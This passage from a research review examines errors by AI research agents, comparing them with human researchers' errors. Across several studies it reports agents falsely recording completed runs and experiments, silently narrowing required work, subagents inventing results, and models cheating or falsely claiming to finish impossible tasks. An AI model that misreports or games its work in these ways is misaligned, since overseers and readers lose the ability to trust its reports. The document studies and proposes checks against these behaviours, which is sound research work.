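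Much of the gap between the rate in *Beyond fabrication* and the higher rates in other audits comes from its definition of fabrication. If an agent saved the output of a fake experiment, FabScore and MLR-Bench would count that as fabrication, but *Beyond fabrication* would probably label the number traceable.

The labelling study also excludes whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices or years. It therefore misses false counts of seeds or training passes. It also misses experiments that were never run if the paper gives no decimal result for them. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found false claims of completed work in 68 submissions, so agents may misstate what they did more often than they invent decimals.

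The evidence can't separate the effect of newer agents from that of the rules, because all nine agents received the same instructions. Rerunning them on the same problems without the tracing rule would measure that rule's effect. Annotators would also need a record of every value the agents computed, including overwritten ones, to tell a fabricated number from a stale one.

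## Why agents miss their own errors

Many of the errors described so far left evidence in the agent's files, where the agent could have found it before finishing the paper. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 trajectories to learn why submissions to *Into the Unknown* fell short. A trajectory is the record of an agent's messages, commands and outputs, so it shows what the agent checked and concluded.

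### Three behaviours in 64 trajectories

The team looked for three behaviours that it had chosen in advance:

- **Lenient self-verification (58 of 64).** The agent treats a narrow check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it.
- **Insufficient backtracking (34).** The agent recognises that it has missed a requirement, but documents the shortfall or carries on instead of trying to fix it.
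- **Self-directed scope reduction (21).** The agent replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal, without permission.

In one case of lenient self-verification, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent printed a count of its runs, which showed ten seeds for four methods and one for the fifth, and then recorded that all five had ten. The record was false, although extra seeds would have changed nothing because the fifth method sampled a fixed grid.

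Insufficient backtracking is different because the agent has already seen the problem. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent whose method lost to the baseline on the full dataset also missed its efficiency target, and its method did worse on three other materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results and wrote the paper, which was honest reporting but left the task unfinished.

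| Agent | Trajectories | Lenient self-verification | Insufficient backtracking | Scope reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

All six trajectories without lenient self-verification came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only agent in this sample with any submission that passed the integrity check. The sample doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the other two agents that sometimes passed, so the rate of 58 in 64 probably overstates how common lenient self-verification is among the best agents.

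The counts also depend on judgment. Claude Opus 5 drafted the audit, including the entries for its own 11 trajectories, and three of the researchers checked it. They agreed on 156 of the 192 entries and settled the other 36 by discussion. Working from a draft may have made them less likely to notice behaviour the model had missed.

### A check that reported 41 of 41

A Claude Fable 5 agent planned to test four families of kernels (functions used in its method) at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but its launch script included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the launch script, it reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept trusting this result in later reviews.

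A check derived from the work it checks inherits the work's omissions. Here the list of expected runs and the list of finished runs both came from the launcher, so an experiment missing from the launcher was missing from both. An independent check would have taken the expected runs from the original plan:

```python
# The agent's check: the launcher supplies the expected runs
missing = set(launcher_runs) - finished_runs

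# An independent check: the plan supplies them
planned = other_planned_runs | {(family, n) for family in families for n in (6, 7)}
missing = planned - finished_runs
```

The second version would have reported 41 of 45 runs and listed the four that were missing. It would still miss an experiment that the task required but the plan left out. Finding that omission requires comparing the plan with the task instructions.

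A scientific check can have the same fault. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent tested a quantum simulation by confirming that its answer converged as the time steps shrank and that energy stayed constant. It later realised that neither test could detect a wrong constant coefficient, because a simulation of the wrong equation can pass both. The agent found and fixed the mistake. But in the same project, it listed eight required combinations of benchmark and hardware layout, checked for only four of them, and declared all eight complete.

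### Long runs and blurred records

Agents may miss their own errors because long projects leave a confusing record and they lose track of what they did. Across agents, longer runs correlate with worse integrity. Lee and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, which is the share of submission pairs in which the longer run passed more of the criteria, minus the share in which it passed fewer.

| Comparison | Somers' D for running time (95% interval) | Somers' D for number of steps (95% interval) |
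|---|---|---|
| Different agents, same problem | −0.31 (−0.45 to −0.17) | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) |
| Same agent, different problems | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.18) | 0.02 (−0.15 to 0.18) |

The link with running time appears only when the comparison mixes agents. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5 hours, but these agents differ in much more than speed. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for slightly less time than Claude Opus 5.5 (4.8 hours versus 5.3), yet it never passed the integrity check, while Opus 5.5 passed four times.

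Comparing one agent's runs on different problems has its own weakness, because harder problems may take longer. *Beyond fabrication* therefore adjusts for the agent and the problem together:

share of integrity criteria passed = β₀ + β₁ × log(hours) + agent effect + problem effect

After this adjustment, the link between running time and errors disappears. If long runs caused errors, β₁ should have stayed clearly negative. This suggests that running time mostly indicates which agent did the work.

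This is evidence against length as the main cause, but the intervals do not rule out a modest effect. Hours are also a crude measure of confusion, since an agent may spend most of them waiting for a model to train. Neither analysis measures how much of the earlier work the agent could still access. The PostTrainBench agent that broke a rule it could no longer access shows that lost information can matter in a particular run.

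### Whether agents can recognise the errors

Agents may miss their own errors because they lack the skill to see them. If so, a fresh copy of the same model should also miss them when it reviews the finished work.

The grading in *Into the Unknown* comes close to this test for one model. As judge, GPT-6 Astra failed four of its own 15 submissions on integrity, using conditions it had known when it wrote the submissions. If those verdicts are right, the model could recognise errors it had left in its own work. But the judge also had to answer a list of specific questions, so the improvement could come from the questions rather than the fresh start.

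A fresh look seems to help less without those questions. The agent assessed the state of its work at each restart, yet nearly all submissions still had inadequate files or records. After a restart, the agent could also find and trust a faulty checker from an earlier session.

Other evidence suggests that agents can find many of their own errors with the right kind of check. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent declared its paper verified after searching the text for placeholders and formatting errors. When it later read the whole paper, it reported nine substantive errors those searches had missed. One was a table listing 17 features for a method that the paper said used 27. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a human expert called one agent's paper dense and heavily hedged, and the agent made much the same complaint in its final review of its own work.

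Agents can recognize a problem without changing their answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence needed to answer questions in a benchmark for AI scientists. In only 35% of these runs did the agents state that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those they gave the expected answer anyway. They therefore acted on the problem in only about 6% of all runs. Giving a best guess would be reasonable if the format demanded an answer, but an agent that did this in a research paper would be presenting prior knowledge as a finding.

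A cleaner test would be to plant known errors in finished projects and have the same model review them in its original session, in a new session, and in a new session with specific questions. Comparing how many errors it catches in each case would separate lack of skill from attachment to earlier work and from choosing the wrong checks.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

Agents also fail to test their own explanations. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a physics simulation and asked whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the fraction of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first, which at 10 metres averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

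Three of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that had to find their own measure calculated the fraction of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. The nanosecond measure shows the opposite. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones lengthened the duration and most of the others fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, both particles averaged 0.51.

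Eulig found that agents defended a sound-looking result with faulty reasoning in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The agents either contradicted their own data or claimed more than the tested conditions supported. One author classified all the runs, which cover a single physics task, so these fractions don't estimate a general rate.

In another condition, the instructions falsely claimed that electrons have the higher fraction of early light. All five Opus agents tested and rejected the claim. One of them then defended its own preferred measure by saying that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. This agent checked a claim it had received more carefully than one it had made itself, but a single run can't establish a general tendency.

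Lack of skill again explains only part of the problem. When the instructions included the nanosecond measure and the physics behind it, all five agents calculated it correctly and recognised that it became unreliable at 25 metres. When agents followed a five-step procedure that included challenging their conclusions, none of the five Opus runs showed the fault, but both Gemini runs did. The procedure also made every agent collect data at three distances, which may have helped the Opus agents more than the challenge did.

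Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by using it to predict the result in a condition that the agent did not use as support, then comparing the prediction with data. This check flagged four of the seven faulty runs, and recalculating the known-good measure flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new runs.

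### Rewards for finished work

Training that rewards work for looking finished might lead agents to overlook errors, as well as to make substitutions without disclosing them. Lee and colleagues and Eulig did not vary how their models were trained, so their studies provide no direct evidence for this explanation either.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit after the researchers removed the evidence for the answers. A model trained on such scores would gain little by paying attention to the data. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since it doesn't show that any developer trained a model on such scores.

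*Into the Unknown* set no deadlines, so they are an unlikely cause of the errors there. The 34 cases of insufficient backtracking fit a preference for finishing, since the agents knew about the shortfall and stopped anyway, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the agents had run out of promising ideas. A reward for finishing explains cases like the 41-of-41 check less well, because the agent took the trouble to write a checker and apparently believed its result.

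### Considering several causes before a repair

Changing how an agent investigates a failure can improve the result without retraining the model. Ma and colleagues argue that agents usually settle on one explanation and repair whatever it points to, so they may keep adjusting settings when the experiment itself is badly designed. Their system SAGE separates the diagnosis from the repair:

1. It summarises the code, logs and results, including whether progress has stalled. One measure is 1 minus the last gain divided by the first. If the first change added 4 points and the last added 0.2, the value is 0.95, which indicates a stall.
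2. A model proposes three to five possible causes, cites evidence for each, and labels each as a problem with the method or with the experimental design.
3. A separate critic, instructed to be sceptical, scores how serious each cause is and corrects the labels.
4. A fixed rule chooses the repair from the top cause's label and score. Another check stops the system from abandoning a hypothesis merely because a valid experiment found a weak effect.

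SAGE sends runs that produce no measurements to a separate code-repair step. On one topic, it first repaired a program with no working entry point, then traced implausible forecasting errors to a silent bug, a wrong denominator in the metric. On another, it noticed that different experimental conditions gave identical outputs and found another silent bug in the program, which had never varied the conditions.

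In the comparison on 12 topics, the version without this method was AutoResearchClaw, the pipeline on which the team built SAGE.

| Measure | SAGE | The AI Scientist-v2 | SAGE without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development (out of 100) | 67.5 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Code execution (out of 100) | 62.5 | 51.7 | 20.8 |
| Result analysis (out of 100) | 34.6 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
| Overall (out of 100) | 52.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |
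| Human rating, six topics (out of 10) | 5.67 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

SAGE obtained task-relevant measurements on 11 topics, compared with 5 for the version without the method. Two of that version's failures came from unrelated technical faults, and excluding those topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the other version on 5 of 10. SAGE's gains over The AI Scientist-v2 are in writing and running code. It scored slightly lower on result analysis, which covers whether the paper's claims match the code and results, although Ma and colleagues consider that gap within the judge's noise.

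The scores out of 100 come from a single model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a separate ten-point scale for paper quality, Opus rated SAGE 1.75 points above the simpler version, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated SAGE only 0.92 points above it. Three human reviewers, who did not know which system wrote which paper, ranked the systems in the same order on the six machine-learning topics. But SAGE's papers averaged only 2.25 out of 10 by the standards of a major conference.

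The team also tested the method with parts removed. Scores ranged from 5 to 8 with the full system, 5 to 7 without the separate critic, 3 to 7 with only one proposed cause, and 0 to 6 without the method. Considering several causes seems to matter more than having a separate critic, but ranges from one judge are weak evidence. The paper's topic-by-topic results also include a 4 for the full system, which is outside the reported range.

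SAGE's diagnosis relies on warning signs such as flat, saturated or implausible results. If a leak raised the image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 93%, the result would look like success and might not prompt a repair. Catching that error requires a check that runs even when the results look good. Queen and colleagues used their audit agents this way during their own research, to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads.

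## Error profiles of agents and human researchers compared

Human researchers also miss errors in their own work, so a high error rate among research agents does not show that people would do better. Comparing the two would require auditing the work of both in the same way, and no published study seems to have done this for the full range of errors found in agents' papers.

### What a fair comparison needs

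Comparing the errors of agents and human researchers would require both to work on the same tasks. The same auditor would then have to check both sets of work, using one definition of error and with equal access to code and logs.

Comparisons of error rates between agents and human researchers need matching tasks, because harder tasks produce more errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures can't show whether agents are less honest than programmers unless programmers attempt the same tasks.

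Wang and colleagues matched the tasks by giving agents the questions behind published papers, but they used the papers' findings as the answer key. Their prompt for classifying errors describes each finding as "the correct conclusion found by human researchers". The human error rate is therefore zero by construction, and an agent that correctly contradicts a mistaken paper loses credit.

Most existing figures don't meet the condition of equal access. Auditors of agents can often read the logs, but auditors of human papers rarely get more than the paper and perhaps some code. Suppose 30% of both human papers and agents' papers pick results by test score. Luo and colleagues measured detection rates of 32% from the paper alone and 67% with logs and code. At those rates, ignoring false alarms, an audit would find the fault in about 10% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' papers.

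If different reviewers grade the human papers and the agents' papers, a gap in the grades may also come from the reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

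Auditors also use the same term for different faults. A "misreported number" can be a p-value that doesn't follow from the test statistic printed beside it, or an accuracy that differs from the agent's log. An auditor can find the first fault by reading the paper but needs the agent's log to find the second.

Two studies of agents already meet some of these conditions. Queen and colleagues gave all their human reviewers the same planted errors. Meng and colleagues converted each system's paper, code and references into a common format and applied the same four checks to all of them. A human team's work could go through those checks too. They also checked whether numbers trace to the experiment log, but that requires recording the source of each claim during writing, which human authors rarely do.

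### Human error rates

The broadest evidence on human errors concerns data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's list at Princeton University, last updated in May 2024, draws on 41 papers that found leakage in 30 fields and identified 648 affected papers in total. Twenty of the 41 also report how many papers they examined, and those twenty found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%). The share ranges from 15% of 122 neuroimaging papers to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging.

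A review appears on the list only if it found errors, so the 55% is not a base rate for science as a whole. The list also covers scientists who use machine learning to make claims about their own subject, such as medicine or law. It leaves out research on machine-learning methods, the kind most research agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four. All four had claimed that complex models outperform logistic regression. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. They say nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so human papers need code audits just as agents' papers do.

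Evidence on weak baselines comes from re-evaluations of particular fields. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 79% of papers in which machine learning beats standard numerical methods for solving partial differential equations used a weak baseline. It also cites replication studies of recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, where properly tuned simple baselines matched complex methods, but it gives no rate for that field.

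Evidence on misreported numbers comes mainly from psychology, where a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics in a paper. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study by Nuijten and colleagues that ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values in papers from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency, and *Beyond fabrication* describes such errors as mostly inadvertent.

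The table sets these human rates beside the nearest figures for agents.

| Error | Human papers | Agents' papers | Why the rates are not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 55% of papers in 20 reviews (list of May 2024) | 17% of submissions used held-out data in development (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) | Reviews enter the human list only if they found errors |
| Weak baseline | 79% of papers claiming to beat numerical solvers (cited in 2024) | 58% of submissions failed to reproduce a baseline (*Into the Unknown*, without Claude Opus 4.8) | An agent can reproduce a weak baseline correctly |
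| Misreported number | About 50% of psychology papers (1985–2013) | 48% of papers had a claim that FabScore labelled fabricated | statcheck reads only the paper, while FabScore compares it with the code |

Agents appear to do better in the first two rows and about the same in the third, but none of the three comparisons is sound.

Human researchers also make most of the other errors found in agents' papers, although it is less clear how often. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices in machine learning. Most involve letting test data influence training, choosing favourable runs or settings, or reporting results misleadingly. Human researchers choose easy benchmarks, select the part of a benchmark where their method wins, and leave negative results unpublished. In one example, keeping the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet. In another, researchers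 who set out to debunk claims about GPT-4 tested GPT-3.5 instead without saying so, which is similar to agents' undisclosed substitutions. Some researchers upload empty files to satisfy a requirement to share code.

Leech and colleagues classify 26 of the 44 practices as plausibly accidental, including tuning a baseline too little and training on test data. They classify reporting a single run without error bars as not accidental. The same fault in an agent's paper could simply be due to a small budget, so an auditor who infers intent should apply the same standard to agents and human researchers. The list shows that the practices occur, but Leech and colleagues say it doesn't measure how common they are.

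### Agents and authors on the same research question

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison when they asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers to grade agents' answers to the questions those papers address. In these "shadow evaluations," the agent can't look up the findings, and the graders, who have spent months on the question, review its answer as they would a conference submission.

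The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. "Personas" examined whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. "TabPFN" was about models that make predictions from tables without retraining. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes materially less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly.

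Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. One author of each original paper then wrote the review.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
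| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators. Seven of the 11 who answered a question about cherry-picking expected the agents to do it, but the agents mostly did the opposite. The Personas agent planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped the claim when an early test found no effect. It later gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its new main claim. The TabPFN agent abandoned each of its initial hypotheses and wrote a paper with a negative result. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse that result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

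The agents' negative findings could also be wrong, because they rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

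In the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check its subagents, caught all five before the final draft. The count would not include a misreport that both the main agent and the people reading the logs missed.

At least one inconsistency reached a final paper. Nguyen noticed that the main text of the TabPFN paper described one statistical test for the alarm and the appendix another. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public. If that version performed worse than the original, the comparison used a weak baseline.

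In the Personas paper, the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure potentially circular, because the score could rise through a change in vocabulary alone. He also wrote that the results seemed to follow from "post hoc choices". This does not contradict the team's review of the logs, which found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments, because an agent can openly report a choice it made after seeing the results.

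In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent worked on the TabPFN question. It used a real dataset whose contents had shifted from the training data, an improvement on Opus's mostly synthetic shifts. It also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution.

The study shows that these agents fell short of a conference standard, but not that they made errors more often than the human authors did. Nobody searched the human authors' logs for dropped hypotheses or misreports by assistants. The human authors also had months to work and far more computing time than the agents. They knew that an agent had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a possible bias, since some of the core team are known for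 doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

### Differences between agents

Agents' error rates differ so much that comparing agents as a group with humans may be a mistake. In *Into the Unknown*, a judge checked whether the code matched the paper. GPT-6 Astra failed none of these checks, while six other agents failed 56% to 84% of them. If a human team failed 40% of the time, it would do much worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than the other six agents.

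*Beyond fabrication* reports the average share of integrity criteria each agent passed, and how often each agent failed the criteria requiring reported numbers to trace to recorded results.

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Number-tracing criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 55.6% |
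| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 38.9% |

Agents differ in how often they make errors and in which kinds they make. GLM-5.3 passed the smallest share of integrity criteria but did better at tracing numbers than the five agents ranked directly above it. Newer models are not always more reliable, since Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.8.

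The agent's identity explains much of the variation in integrity scores between submissions. In the regression in *Beyond fabrication*, running time alone accounts for 11% of this variation. Adding the agent's identity raises the figure to 61%, and also adding the research problem raises it to 77%.

These differences can't all be attributed to the models. The agents ran in different harnesses, and a program that checked whether the work was complete failed to run at a much higher rate for some Claude-based agents than for others. The size of the differences also depends on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions, it marked 1.3% of the criteria as failed for OpenAI's agents, 8.1% for Anthropic's and 23.9% for the open-weight ones, compared with 3.5%, 16.7% and 27.6% when GPT-6 Astra graded the same submissions. The order is the same, but the gap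 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents is about half as large with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

### Whether agents' errors are harder to catch

One argument is that agents' errors could do more harm than people's, even if both made equally many, because agents' errors repeat across copies of the same model, come in polished prose, and leave readers with no author to question. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop part of this argument for research on whether AI systems are safe. They give reasons and examples but do not measure agents' errors against human ones.

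Copies of an agent share weights and training data, so they may make the same mistake. Suppose five teams repeat the learning-rate experiment and each has a 20% chance of leaking test data. All five leak about once in 3,000 attempts if the teams err independently, but 20% of the time if they are copies that always err together. The average number of leaks is one in both cases, but agreement between copies is much weaker evidence that the result is right than agreement between independent teams.

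Some evidence suggests that agents tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on a list in about 80% of runs, and three of Eulig's five Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose the same misleading measure. In the shadow evaluations, even a model from another developer repeated most of the failures. But it is unknown how strong this tendency is in full research projects. In *Into the Unknown*, each agent attempted each problem only once, so the results can't show whether a second copy would have made the same mistake.

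Human errors also spread. Two of the four civil-war papers had leakage because they reused a dataset in which someone had already filled in the missing values. A review of legal research on the Princeton list found leakage problems in 156 of 171 papers. Human researchers share methods, textbooks and datasets, so they differ from agents here only in degree, and nobody has measured the difference.

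*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an exchange from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare a paper, gave accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the paper's structure, with no obvious difference in tone. After a person noticed the problem, the model admitted, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, but it shows why correct numbers are a poor reason to trust the text around them.

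*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) tested how convincing a wholly fabricated paper can be. Its dataset contains 1,173 generated papers with invented tables and 1,215 human-written papers, all on language processing. In a human study, people found the generated papers hard to distinguish from real ones. Many of the generated papers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models could probably produce more convincing ones. Because the fabrication was deliberate, the study provides little evidence about how research agents present accidental errors.

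In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, both reviewers found the agents' prose dense and hard to follow, even after the request for a more readable draft. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations but thought it sometimes overstated them. Dense writing can hide errors as well as polished writing can, because readers struggle to find the important claims. But the civil-war papers show that readers can miss errors in human prose too, so style alone doesn't make agents' errors harder to find.

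Bowkis and colleagues worry that if developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers don't notice. The invented ablations that raised an AI reviewer's score in the study by Miyai and colleagues fit this pattern, although they arose from feedback during writing, not from training. Human researchers also adapt to reviewers, since publishing usually requires them to show that their own method is best. Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on agents to be stronger, but acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

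They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Most errors that audits have found so far are more familiar, as the list by Leech and colleagues shows. That could partly be because auditors look for errors they already know.

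*Beyond fabrication* points out that people often read an agent's report without ever seeing its code or logs. They can ask the agent why a run is missing, as they could ask a human author, but the agent may no longer have the relevant information. In the shadow evaluations, the harness bug forced the session to restart 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the Personas project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. By the end, it had to rely partly on its files, which another reader could also consult.

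Fable 5's admission shows that questioning an agent can work, but only after someone has found the error. Human authors can also misremember, and those with a reputation to protect have a reason to defend the paper. An explanation from either is useful mainly when the reader can check it against the records.

### The case for agents: logs and reruns

An agent's work can be easier to check than a person's because the harness can record every step. Kirgis and colleagues could count the five subagent misreports only because they had the logs. If a student misreported a result and a supervisor corrected it before publication, outsiders would probably never know. The agents in the shadow evaluations also supplied a script to reproduce all their results, although the accompanying files were poorly organised.

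Records like these let reviewers check more than a paper's text. *FARS* (2026) paired human expert reviews of its system's papers with an audit of each paper's source files. It argues that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code. Agents can produce papers faster than experts can review them, which limits this advantage. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who face large volumes of work will feel pressure to check it quickly and will miss more errors.

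Complete logs are also less common than the argument requires. Nearly all submissions to *Into the Unknown* had inadequate files or records, and some working directories were too large to check easily. *Beyond fabrication* tried to run its number checker on all 135 submissions but finished only 102. Sixteen exceeded a 10 GB storage limit, 15 had result files so large that the checker timed out, and two failed for other reasons.

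Rerunning an agent's code can reveal a missing file or a score that depends on an unstated setting, and so can rerunning a human team's code if the team publishes it. Unlike a human team, a fresh copy of the agent can attempt the same question again with no memory of the first attempt. Researchers could run twenty copies, count how many make a particular error, then change one instruction and repeat the test. This would also measure how often different copies make the same errors.

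Such a test must use the same model each time, but developers can change commercial models without notice. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which the performance of more than 60% changed substantially over time. A rerun months later may therefore test a different agent unless the developer keeps the original version available.
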